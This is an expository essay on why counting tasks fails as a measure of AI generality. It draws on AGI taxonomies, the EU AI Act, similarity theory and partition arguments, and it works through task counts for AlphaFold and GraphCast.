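# Counting tasks in breadth-based definitions of AI generality

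## Generality as the number of tasks a system can do

In artificial intelligence (AI), a system's generality is the breadth of what it can do. A chess program can only play chess, while a large language model, which learns from text and produces text, can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a computer program. Researchers call the chess program narrow and the language model general, and many express the difference as a count, with a narrow system doing one or a few tasks and a general system doing many. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, often use such a count, as does the European Union's AI Act, which refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks".

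Counting the tasks a system can do requires deciding what counts as one task, which is hard. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. This can be described as one task or as some 200 million, since AlphaFold has predicted structures for about that many proteins, and a biologist who has worked out one protein's shape still has to work out the next. Both descriptions are accurate, but AlphaFold is among the narrowest AI systems in use under the first and does more tasks than any person ever will under the second. The same difficulty arises with a global weather model, which gives a forecast for every place and hour, and with a model that writes code in many programming languages.

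The difficulty of counting tasks predates these systems and is not limited to AI. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which treats intelligence as a property of an agent in a context, calls the question of how to count distinct cognitive capacities "underdiscussed and unresolved" in the study of cognition generally.

### Instances, tasks and partitions

A few terms keep the discussion straight, and a restaurant kitchen can illustrate all of them.

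A *task instance* is one input that a system has to handle. In the kitchen, it is a single order, such as the omelette for table six this evening. For AlphaFold, it is one protein sequence.

A *task* is a set of instances that people treat as one thing to be able to do, together with a standard of success. For example, the task of making omelettes includes every omelette order, and success means that the guest does not send the plate back. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) also includes the standard in the task, which it defines as a description of the states of the environment that the system should bring about or avoid. One task can have many instances. In an example from *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the subject sees two panels of dots and chooses the panel with fewer. The number and size of the dots vary at random, so there are a very large number of possible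 pairs of panels, and the paper treats them all as one task.

A *partition* divides all the instances under consideration into tasks, with each instance in exactly one task. For example, a kitchen could partition its orders by station (eggs, grill, fish, pastry) or by dish. The partition by dish has a finer *grain*, meaning it divides the same orders into more, smaller tasks. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* similarly notes that one can divide tasks into subtasks in various ways.

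The *competence threshold* is the performance a system must reach on a task for that task to count. For example, a head cook might require that guests send back no more than one plate in twenty. The *breadth threshold* is the number or share of tasks a system must do to be called "general". The head cook might call someone an all-round cook only if they can competently do more than half the tasks in the kitchen.

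### The breadth score

With these terms the usual idea of generality fits in one line. The breadth score of a system *S* on a set of tasks *T* is

$$B(S, T) = \left|\{\, t \in T : p_S(t) \ge c_t \,\}\right|$$

where $p_S(t)$ is the performance of *S* on task *t*, $c_t$ is the competence threshold for that task, and the vertical bars mean "the number of members of". Dividing by the number of tasks in *T* turns the count into a share.

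Suppose the kitchen has four stations and offers 20 dishes: 12 egg dishes, 4 grilled dishes, 2 fish dishes and 2 pastries. One cook makes all the egg dishes well and can make nothing else. The cook is competent at 1 of 4 tasks (25%) if each station counts as a task, and at 12 of 20 (60%) if each dish does. With a breadth threshold of one half, the same cook is an egg specialist when tasks are counted by station and an all-round cook when they are counted by dish.

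Somebody has to supply the set of tasks *T* before the formula can return a number, and no step of the calculation checks whether that set is sensible.

Grain also affects $p_S(t)$. Performance on a coarse task is an average over its instances, so a system can pass the task while consistently failing one kind of instance. If the egg cook ruins every soufflé, but guests order soufflés less than one time in twenty, the egg station still passes. If tasks are divided by dish, making soufflés is a separate task, and the cook fails it. A finer partition can therefore reveal failures as well as increase the number of successes.

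Whether a definition uses the number of tasks or the share also matters. If protein-structure prediction is one entry on a list of 1,000 tasks, and the only one AlphaFold can do, AlphaFold's share is 0.1%. If that entry is split into 200 million tasks while the other 999 stay whole, the share rises above 99.999%. The obvious remedy is to split the other 999 just as finely, but it is unclear what that would mean when one entry is about proteins and another is about contracts.

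More elaborate mathematics does not remove the input. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model *M* as its expected performance

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *Q* is a probability distribution over tasks. This version has no competence threshold. If two tasks have equal weight, half-success on both is worth as much as full success on one and failure on the other. The distribution *Q* takes over the job of *T* and adds weights, so that a task with twice the probability counts double. Dhar and colleagues see it as a merit of their approach that nobody has to name a canonical set of core tasks; a diverse and representative sample at the time of evaluation will do. But a sample is representative only relative to some *Q*, and their argument starts with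 *Q* already in place. Their own illustration uses robots that play handball, badminton and polo, which are tasks that come ready divided.

### Narrow and general systems in "Levels of AGI"

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", which is the breadth score in words. It then classifies systems in a grid. The rows are levels of performance, starting with no AI and rising through "emerging" (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th) and "exceptional" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than every human). The columns separate narrow systems, which handle a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", from general ones,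 which handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks" that must include metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold in the narrow column at the highest level, "superhuman", alongside the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish, because it "performs a single task" above the level of the world's top scientists. They do not justify calling this a "single" task, and later papers have adopted the description. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly follows them and includes protein-structure prediction in a short list of superhuman achievements, with Go and shogi. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third column, "Broad", between narrow and general, for systems that combine some number of expert-level skills with performance on general tasks, but keeps AlphaFold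 under narrow.

Counting AlphaFold's tasks differently would probably not move it from the "Narrow" column to the "General" column, given how the columns are worded. "Narrow" covers a single task or a set of tasks with a clear scope, and "predict the structure of any of these 200 million proteins" is a very clear scope. "General" requires metacognition, and AlphaFold cannot learn an unrelated skill on request or judge when to ask a human for help. These conditions about scope and metacognition keep AlphaFold in the "Narrow" column, which the definition of generality as a range of tasks would not do by itself.

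The grid also places the same kind of system in both columns. As of September 2023, ChatGPT and its competitors are in the general column at the "emerging" level. State-of-the-art language models are in the narrow column, one level higher, "for a subset of tasks" such as writing short essays and simple coding. The two entries are consistent because each describes a system together with a list of tasks, and they use different sets *T*.

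Morris and colleagues explicitly leave open which tasks should make up the criterion for generality and what proportion of them a system must master. They expect this proportion to be very high but below 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. They do not set a figure such as 90%. Since nobody can list everything that a sufficiently general intelligence could do, they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

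They do offer a shortcut for showing that a system is not an AGI at some level, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This does less to avoid the counting problem if the pass mark is below 100%, because a few failures prove nothing and somebody has to say how many failures there are and out of how many tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scheme, still finds a lack of empirical grounding in the field and proposes a cognitive framework to address it.

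### Five degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the scheme of Morris and colleagues a valuable starting point but object to its two columns. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting the effects of an AI agent (a system that pursues goals with limited outside control) requires knowing how general it is. They propose a null value, G.0, for a system that can perform no task in any domain, and five degrees above it, then rate four systems.

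| Degree | What the agent can do | Systems with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 Single speciality | One specific task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 Task domain mastery | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Several domains that call on different cognitive capabilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
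| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive tasks | None of the four |
| G.5 Fully general AI system | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None of the four |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rate a protein-structure predictor, but their wording mostly settles where AlphaFold belongs on their scale. It belongs at G.1 if it does one task, and at G.2 if it does 200 million, since those tasks share a structure and a type of objective. Counts that differ by a factor of 200 million therefore change the rating by only one step. This is because the lowest degree refers to a task, while the higher ones refer mainly to domains, and G.3 requires that the domains draw on different capabilities.

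This improves on a bare count, but the lower end of the scale still depends on how tasks are described. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Waymo's car at G.2 because it handles the "bundle of tasks" that driving and navigation require, and they put AlphaGo at G.1 because it works only within the game of Go. Yet a Go player could list openings, endgames and estimating territory as separate skills, and a passenger could say that the car does only one thing, getting people safely to where they are going. The upper degrees need a rule for telling domains apart, which raises the same question of how finely to divide them.

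### What the count leaves out, and why it matters

The number of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Performance affects the breadth score only through the competence threshold, so AlphaFold gains no extra breadth from beating every scientist. The number of tasks is also separate from how quickly the system learns new ones. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) calls this skill-acquisition efficiency and distinguishes it from a system's scope and the highest skill it can reach within that scope. Morris and colleagues still include learning in generality, on the practical grounds that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance.

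How tasks are counted matters for AI policy because some proposals depend on distinguishing specialized systems from general ones. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that people should not build AGI or superintelligence and should build other kinds of AI instead. A policy that allows superhuman skill at protein folding but forbids superhuman skill at everything needs a test to tell the two apart. The essay defines narrow AI as AI trained for "a specific task or family of tasks" and includes AlphaFold among its examples. It doesn't specify how large a family can be before the AI stops being narrow, so it is unclear whether a code model that works in many programming languages would qualify.

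*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) tries to be more exact by calling a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, regardless of its internal workings. A company with accounting, sales and personnel departments still counts as specialised if it offers its customers few services. This rule prevents anyone from making a specialist look general by listing its internal workings, but it leaves unclear whether a biologist who submits two proteins to AlphaFold has asked for two tasks or for the same task twice. The paper raises a similar worry about the term "use case". When a language model translates messages on a social media platform, it is unclear whether the use case is "social media" or something else.

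*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), a paper addressed to EU policymakers, includes the most literal version of the breadth score among its options. The EU would first list distinct tasks, which gives *T*, and then set a threshold number to separate fixed-purpose systems from general-purpose ones, which gives the breadth threshold. According to the paper, the proposal works only if the list is credible. With the same threshold number, a regulator who listed tasks coarsely and one who listed them finely could classify the same model differently.

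## The argument that nothing fixes the number of tasks

AlphaFold does one task or 200 million, and the egg cook is a specialist or an all-rounder, depending on how somebody sorts the instances. Both cases follow from one argument:

1. A breadth score depends on a partition.
2. Many partitions fit the same instances.
3. Neither logic nor the system's behaviour selects one of them.
4. Therefore, what a specialist can do does not settle whether it is narrow.

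The conclusion does not quite follow as it stands, because the argument also needs different partitions to give different results for the system in question. A system that solves every instance scores 100% under every partition, and one that solves none scores 0%. Results do differ for a specialist such as AlphaFold, but showing this takes some arithmetic, which comes after the discussion of the premises.

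### Whether the score depends on a partition

The formula for the breadth score contains a set of tasks *T*, so the premise is true of that formula by definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a broader claim, defining AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing time. On this account, "this system is an AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies all four.

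Majumdar supports this with a dilemma about the phrase "can solve any problem". If the phrase covers every problem, it includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop. If somebody narrows the class of problems until a system can solve all of them, the narrowing "carries all the substantive content" and the word "any" adds nothing.

A list of tasks narrows the class in this way, and splitting one entry gives its subject more weight, as with the 200 million proteins. Majumdar proves that even a tiny change in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status, if the change moves weight onto tasks where the system's performance collapses. Changing how finely tasks are divided can shift the distribution much more.

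Measuring generality in some other way, such as by how efficiently a system learns, avoids the premise, but it abandons the breadth score rather than defending it.

### How many partitions there are

Suppose there are only four instances: predict the shape of insulin, predict the shape of haemoglobin, translate a letter and summarise a contract. There are 15 ways to partition them into tasks, and for ten instances there are 115,975.

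Most of these partitions are silly. Nobody would put insulin and the contract into one task and haemoglobin and the letter into another. But many sensible partitions remain. A biologist can sort proteins by function, size or source organism, and a translation agency can sort letters by language, subject or client. These groupings cut across one another, so they are not just finer and coarser versions of a single scheme.

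Tasks can also be combined. Majumdar's framework includes an operation that joins two tasks into another, for instance by requiring one after the other. Someone who can translate a letter and summarise a contract can usually also translate a contract and then summarise the translation. One can count this as a third task or as the other two done in succession.

### Whether logic selects a partition

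Logic does single out two partitions, one that puts every instance into a single task and one that makes every instance a separate task.

Treating everything as one task, or every instance as its own task, gives a score that is not much use. In the first case, each system scores either 1 or 0, so a chess program gets the same score as a language model that still fails the task as a whole. In the second, the score is the number of instances a system solves, which mostly reflects how many inputs can be written down. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so there are $20^{100}$ possible chains of 100 links, or more than $10^{130}$. A protein predictor would get an enormous score because so many chains are possible, and a language model could overtake it just by accepting longer texts.

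A useful partition lies somewhere between these two. The obvious way to find one is to group similar instances, which requires first deciding how much each predicate counts toward similarity. This requirement follows from the ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 and named after Hans Christian Andersen's story. According to the theorem, if similarity is the number of predicates two things share, and every possible predicate counts equally, then an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

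A predicate is something that is true or false of a thing, such as "is a protein". To count predicates, one can treat each as the set of things it is true of. With *n* distinguishable things, each thing is either in the set or out of it, so there are $2^n$ predicates. A predicate that is true of two particular things must have both in its set, but each of the other $n-2$ things can be in or out, so any two things share $2^{n-2}$ predicates.

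With the four instances above, there are 16 predicates and every pair shares 4 of them. Insulin and haemoglobin share these:

- the set with just the two of them
- the set that also includes the letter
- the set that also includes the contract
- the set of all four

Insulin and the contract also share four sets: the pair alone, the pair with haemoglobin, the pair with the letter, and all four items. By this measure, insulin is as similar to the contract as it is to haemoglobin.

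In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson turns the count into a degree of resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. In the example, 4 predicates are true of both instances, 4 only of the first and 4 only of the second, so the degree is 4/12, or one third. It is one third for every pair, whatever the finite number of things.

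The theorem is about similarity and not directly about tasks, but a parallel result holds for partitions. Every pair of instances, whether insulin and haemoglobin or insulin and the contract, is in the same task in 5 of the 15 partitions of the four instances. Someone who gives all partitions equal weight therefore learns nothing about which instances belong together.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). As Blumson quotes him, any two things in a universe of three "belong together in exactly two classes". Goodman counted classes of things, whereas Watanabe counted predicates. Blumson reconstructs the argument for predicates so that it does not depend on the view that every class is a property. He also finds that the problem arises with only a handful of things, so it isn't caused by the difficulties that often come with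 infinite counts, even though there are infinitely many predicates in reality.

### Natural kinds and weights

Most people will want to reply that "is insulin or a contract" is not a genuine property. Philosophers develop this reply by saying that there are natural kinds, whose members belong together regardless of what anyone thinks, and that only natural properties count towards similarity.

Blumson tests several ways of separating the natural properties from the rest by their logical form, and none of them works:

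- Suppose the natural properties are all the predicates that are true of at least one thing. The degree of resemblance is then still one third for every pair.
- Suppose they are only the most specific predicates. Each thing then has exactly one property, two different things share none, and the degree is zero for every pair.
- The philosopher David Armstrong lets properties combine with "and", as long as something has both, but not with "or". The degree is again zero for every pair. "Red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square". If something is both red and square, then "red and square" is a property, which makes "red" a forbidden "or" combination. Blumson shows that each thing ends up with a single property.

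A biologist could ignore logical form and divide tasks by biology's natural kinds. This rules out a single task that consists of predicting insulin's shape and summarising contracts. But natural kinds nest. Haemoglobin belongs to the globin family, globins are proteins, and proteins are molecules. If all of these are natural kinds, one can count tasks at any of these levels, so natural kinds don't determine how finely to divide tasks. It is also unclear how they would apply to contracts.

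Silly-looking groupings can also be useful. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats the ugly duckling and Goodman's invented word "grue" as two examples of the same relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both. Something is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. One could similarly define the seemingly absurd task of predicting protein structures before noon and translating letters afterwards. Yet "covering the night shift" is an ordinary task, and its instances have only the time of day in common.

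Blumson's own solution is to count every property but give each one a weight. Giving natural properties a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 has the same effect as counting only the natural ones. Weights also allow for degrees. For example, "red or orange" should weigh more than "yellow or purple", since red and orange things resemble each other in colour and yellow and purple things don't. Blumson leaves open whether the weights measure how natural a property is, as David Lewis held, or how important it is to someone, as Goodman held. He can do so because he wants to explain what resemblance is, but someone who wants to count tasks needs the actual weights.

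Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, proposes weights that do not depend on anyone's interests. Each predicate becomes a computer program that generates the set of things of which the predicate is true, and shorter programs get more weight. A set that follows a simple rule therefore outweighs one that needs a long list of exceptions. A program *p* of length $|p|$ has weight $e^{-\beta|p|}$, where $\beta$ is a number that controls how much brevity matters. Imafuku then defines

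$$F_\beta(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ni x} e^{-\beta|p|}$$

where the sum runs over all the programs that generate a set containing *x* when they run on a computer *U*. $F_\beta(x,y)$ is the same expression for sets that contain both *x* and *y*. The difference $F_\beta(x,y) - F_\beta(x)$ is the cost of adding *y* to *x*, and a low cost means that the two are similar.

When $\beta$ is very large, only the shortest programs matter, and the measure is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all programs count equally and the ugly duckling theorem applies again. The measure is objective once someone has chosen $\beta$ and the computer *U*, which matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in.

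Even with those choices made, the result is a degree of similarity, and a partition needs a yes or no for every pair of instances. A cut-off can turn degrees into yes-or-no answers, but those answers may not fit any partition. Translating from Spanish may be close enough to translating from Portuguese, and to translating from Italian, to count as the same task, while Portuguese and Italian fall just outside the cut-off. Treating all three as one task would then group a pair that is too far apart, and splitting them into two or three tasks would separate a pair that is close enough.

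### Whether behaviour selects a partition

Another idea is that a system's successes and failures mark the boundaries between tasks. AlphaFold can predict protein structures but cannot read a contract, so these seem to be separate tasks.

But if we divide tasks by whether a system succeeds or fails, then every system that solves some instances but not all of them faces exactly two tasks and can do one. A chess program and a language model would get the same score. The boundaries between tasks would also differ between systems, so nobody could use them to compare two systems.

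Epistemology has a closely related problem. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that every particular process belongs to many types, and that these types are not equally reliable. Suppose somebody looks through a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. This is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is much more reliable. It is also a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, although this obstruction is transparent. Reliabilists have to say which type determines whether the belief is justified.

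This is the problem of the cook who ruins soufflés, with "task" in place of "type of process" and the performance $p_S(t)$ in place of "reliability". One AlphaFold prediction can likewise belong to a task covering all proteins, which AlphaFold passes, and to a task covering some smaller class of proteins, which it fails.

PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives a similar example at three levels of specificity: visual perception, visual perception in favourable conditions, and visual perception in favourable conditions at this exact place and time. The last type contains a single belief, so it is perfectly reliable if the belief is true. Likewise, a task with one instance is always a complete success or a complete failure, so the competence threshold makes no difference.

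One proposed solution, in *Belief-independent processes and the generality problem for reliabilism* (2005), is to treat a process as a function from states of the world to beliefs. The equivalent for AI would be to count one task for each function that a system computes. AlphaFold takes an amino acid sequence and returns a structure, so it does one task, as most people would say. But a language model also computes a single function, from text to text, so it would be just as narrow as AlphaFold. Someone could divide that function into smaller ones, such as translation and summarising, but would then need a rule for where to divide it. According to the summary on PhilArchive, it is still undecided which solution to the generality problem, if any, is satisfactory.

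Weatherson points out in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that one also has to pick out the particular process that led to the belief before asking which type it belongs to. There is more than one candidate for that process. The same problem arises for AI systems, because someone has to decide what counts as an instance before a partition can divide the instances into tasks. A ten-day weather forecast for Paris could be one instance or ten, and a long conversation with a language model could be one instance or as many as there are messages.

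### Whether a system's inner workings help

How a system works internally might determine how many tasks it performs, even though its outputs don't. If one mechanism handles two kinds of input, perhaps handling both is a single task.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, distinguishes two views about what a task is. On one view, a task is what a mechanism does, or what it has the function of doing. On the other, which Rumana prefers, the situation and the instructions define the task by determining which responses are correct, regardless of which mechanism responds. Her example is a memory experiment that Sternberg ran in the 1960s. Participants read a list of numbers, waited, and then saw a test number. They pulled one lever if the number had been on the list and another if it had not.

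The instructions determine which lever is correct on every trial, so they give the standard of success, but they do not settle whether remembering a list of numbers and remembering a list of letters are the same task. Someone who holds that tasks depend on mechanisms can say they are the same task if people search both lists in the same way.

Applying this rule requires knowing how people search. One cannot tell this from their answers alone, because someone who checks the whole list every time gives the same answers as someone who stops at the first match. Sternberg inferred that people check the whole list because they took equally long to respond whether or not the number was on it.

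Counting mechanisms also requires deciding how finely to describe them. Rumana matches five steps in the task, from marks on paper to the correct lever, with five steps in the participant. The match holds only for a coarse description of the participant, since a finer one would include every comparison with an entry on the list. *Extended Intelligence* calls the corresponding question of how finely to describe cognitive capacities unresolved. A protein predictor that handles all its inputs with one network may look like one mechanism, but a language model may look like one too.

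### Whether purpose selects a partition

The most promising reply is that people's purposes determine how finely to divide tasks. In Goodman's example of baggage at an airport, a spectator may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about where they are going. Two bags can be alike for the pilot and completely different for the passenger. Goodman concludes that similarity cannot be a fixed relation, because which properties matter depends on context and interest. But once the pilot has to balance the aeroplane, he knows which bags are alike for that purpose and cannot choose a different answer.

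The same is true of tasks. An antibody laboratory considering a protein predictor should count antibodies as a separate task, because good average performance on all proteins is no help if the predictor fails on antibodies. A ministry that wants to know which occupations AI will affect may be able to count all proteins as one task. Each has a reason for its choice and could get it wrong.

This appeal to purpose is a good answer to anyone who concludes that all counts are equally good. But it does not refute the argument, because the purpose belongs to the people counting the tasks, not to the system. It is consistent with the conclusion that a specialist system's abilities do not settle whether the system is narrow.

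Purposes, like tasks, can be described broadly or narrowly. A researcher may want to improve medicine, to find a treatment for malaria and to know the shape of one enzyme in the malaria parasite, all at the same time. People who define AGI also usually want a verdict that applies to everybody, so they would have to choose one purpose or find a way to combine many.

### An example with two systems

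Suppose system A only predicts protein structures. System B translates, summarises and answers questions about texts, but cannot work with proteins. In the table, A is competent at every protein task and B at every language task.

| How somebody divides the work | A's score | B's score | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins are one task, language is three | 1 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
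| Each of those four tasks is split into four | 4 | 12 | 25% | 75% |
| Only proteins are split, into five classes | 5 | 3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

With a breadth threshold of one half, B is general and A is narrow in the first two rows, but the last row reverses this. The five classes could be enzymes, antibodies, transport proteins, structural proteins and all other proteins, so the result does not depend on a strange partition. A counts as broader than B whenever somebody divides proteins into more pieces than the three language tasks have in total.

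Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, to help apply the AI Act's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks". They treat a model as general-purpose if it performs competently across a wide range of cognitive domains. They add in a footnote that one could interpret "tasks" as either domains or specific problem types and get the same effect, as long as one specifies "wide range" suitably.

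Raising the threshold in proportion to the number of tasks works when every task splits into the same number of parts. Suppose a model must do 2 of the 4 original tasks to count as general-purpose. If somebody splits each task into four, the requirement becomes 8 of 16. Model A fails both versions, with scores of 1 and 4, and model B passes both, with scores of 3 and 12.

It also requires a system to pass every part of any task it passes and fail every part of any task it fails. Suppose a third system, C, solves half of the problem types in each of the four tasks. It solves 8 of the 16 problem types and passes the finer version. If solving half of a task's problem types falls below the competence threshold for the whole task, C passes 0 of the 4 tasks and fails the coarser version.

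When somebody splits only one area, no threshold can restore the original result. A scores 5 and B scores 3, so A passes any threshold that B passes.

Burden and colleagues could reply that a suitable meaning of "wide range" need not be a single number. A regulator could require competence in at least two of the original four areas, or count each class of proteins as one fifth of a task. Either rule would make B general-purpose but not A. On this reading the footnote is correct, but both rules restore the original coarse partition, because the regulator still has to decide that proteins are one area and that translation and summarising are two.

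### What holds under every partition

Some comparisons do not depend on the partition. The derivation below uses only the definitions of instance, task and partition, and does not come from the works cited above.

Take a finite set of instances and say that a system does a task only if it solves every instance in the task. Let $S_A$ be the set of instances that system A solves and $S_B$ the set that system B solves.

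If A solves every instance that B solves, A scores at least as high as B under every partition. Any task that B does contains only instances in $S_B$, which are all in $S_A$, so A does the task too.

If systems A and B each solve an instance that the other does not, and some instance defeats both, then one partition of the instances into tasks ranks A first and another ranks B first. A ranks first if each instance it solves is a separate task and all the remaining instances, which only B or neither system solves, form one big task.

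Neither system does the big task, because it contains an instance that defeats both. A does all the single-instance tasks, so its score is the number of instances in $S_A$. B does only those whose instances it also solves, so its score is the number of instances in both $S_A$ and $S_B$. A solves at least one instance that B does not, and therefore

$$|S_A| \ge |S_A \cap S_B| + 1 > |S_A \cap S_B|$$

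which puts A ahead. Swapping the roles of A and B gives a partition that puts B ahead.

Suppose A solves two proteins, B translates three letters, and neither can translate a tablet in an undeciphered script. If each protein counts as a task and the letters and the tablet together count as one task, A leads by 2 to 0. If each letter counts as a task and the proteins and the tablet together count as one task, B leads by 3 to 0.

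The general result requires the instance that neither system solves. If there are only two instances, and A solves one and B the other, the systems tie 1 to 1 if the instances are separate tasks and 0 to 0 if they are a single task. In practice, instances that neither system solves are easy to find, since there are plenty of problems that no current system can solve.

If a system must solve every instance, one undeciphered tablet can make it fail a whole task. A looser competence threshold makes this harder, but still possible. Suppose a system must solve 90% of a task's instances, and the task has 90 instances, which only B solves. Adding 11 instances that neither system solves makes B fail, since 90 out of 101 is just under 90%. The result about a system that solves everything its rival does remains true with any such threshold, because that system's success rate is at least as high on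 every task.

However, that result covers few interesting comparisons. To be at least as broad as AlphaFold under every partition, a language model would have to correctly predict every protein structure that AlphaFold does. For the reverse to hold, AlphaFold would have to translate and summarise. Each system fails many instances that the other solves, so the language model is broader under some partitions and AlphaFold under others.

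Sorting proteins into five familiar classes was enough to put system A ahead of system B, the language model. So even if one rejects the partitions in the proof because they lump unrelated instances together, ranking the language model first still requires a reason not to divide proteins more finely than language.

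## Protein, weather and code models counted at several grains

People who build and test specialist AI systems have already divided up their fields for purposes other than measuring generality. Biologists group proteins to trace how they evolved, and forecasters score temperature and wind separately to see where a model goes wrong. These divisions give real counts, from one task to several billion, that can replace the five invented classes of protein.

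### Protein structures

AlphaFold does one task if the task is to predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) traces the work back to the question, from the early days of the field, of whether anyone can do this. *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* explains that, for each amino acid sequence, the AlphaFold database holds a single predicted shape and a table of how uncertain the distance is between each pair of amino acids.

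At the other extreme, each protein is a task. Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, worked with a version of the database that held 214,684,311 predicted structures. They wanted to group related proteins, but comparing every structure with every other would have kept a 64-core computer busy for about ten years. They therefore worked in stages:

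1. They grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 50% identical and overlapped by at least 90%. This gave 52,327,413 groups.
2. They took the structure with the highest confidence from each group and compared the shapes, which left 18,661,407 groups.
3. They removed every sequence that the source catalogue labels as a fragment. This left 2,302,908 groups with at least two members, and 13,012,338 structures that matched nothing else.

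Any of these could be the number of tasks, and so could 15,315,246 if each structure with no match counts as its own task. The cut-offs are also choices, and requiring sequences to be 60% identical instead of 50% would produce more groups.

One can also divide more finely than by protein, since many proteins consist of several domains, parts that each fold into their own compact unit. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, report that the database now has over 361 million domain annotations, covering over 165 million proteins. Where possible, it also matches each domain to CATH, a hierarchical classification. Its upper levels group domains by overall fold, so they offer several coarser grains.

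The number of proteins in the database can also change while AlphaFold stays the same. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with the June 2025 release of UniProt, the catalogue that supplies the sequences. The update that Bertoni and colleagues describe brought the database into line with that release. It also added isoforms, variants of a protein that come from the same gene. Each isoform has its own sequence, so counting by sequence makes each one a new task, even when it differs from an existing entry by only a short stretch.

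All these counts are for proteins on their own. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It takes a list of molecules and predicts the shape of the whole complex. The added partners change the count most at the coarse end of the scale, where a model that handles only single proteins does one task. With AlphaFold 3, a protein can be alone or bound to one of four kinds of partner (another protein, DNA, RNA or a small molecule), which makes five tasks. If mixtures count separately, each kind of partner can be present or absent, which makes $2^4 = 16$ combinations.

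CASP, the field's main contest, also separates single proteins from complexes. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* describes it as a biennial community experiment to establish the state of the art. AlphaFold 2 beat the other methods by a wide margin at CASP14, but predicting single proteins well doesn't establish that a method can also predict complexes.

### Weather forecasts

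GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, is a useful starting point because the paper *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives every number used in the count. The model predicts the world's weather six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, reaching a ten-day forecast after 40 steps.

Each state covers a grid of 1,038,240 points around the globe. At every point there are 5 surface variables, such as temperature and rainfall, and 6 variables for the air above, such as wind and humidity. GraphCast predicts those 6 at 37 levels of altitude, so the number of values at each point is

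$$5 + 6 \times 37 = 227$$

One GraphCast weather state has 235,680,480 values, and a ten-day forecast has about 9.4 billion. If predicting one variable in one place at one time counts as a task, GraphCast does about 9.4 billion tasks in under a minute.

Lam and colleagues scored the weather model GraphCast on 1,380 targets. They took 69 of the 227 combinations of variable and altitude and checked each at 20 lead times (how far ahead the forecast is for), from 12 hours to ten days. The variables came from a scorecard of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the altitudes from the WeatherBench benchmark. Their main score counts each altitude as a separate target but averages over locations, so Paris and Nairobi are combined. The owner of a wind farm would separate locations too, because only the wind at one place and one height matters to the farm.

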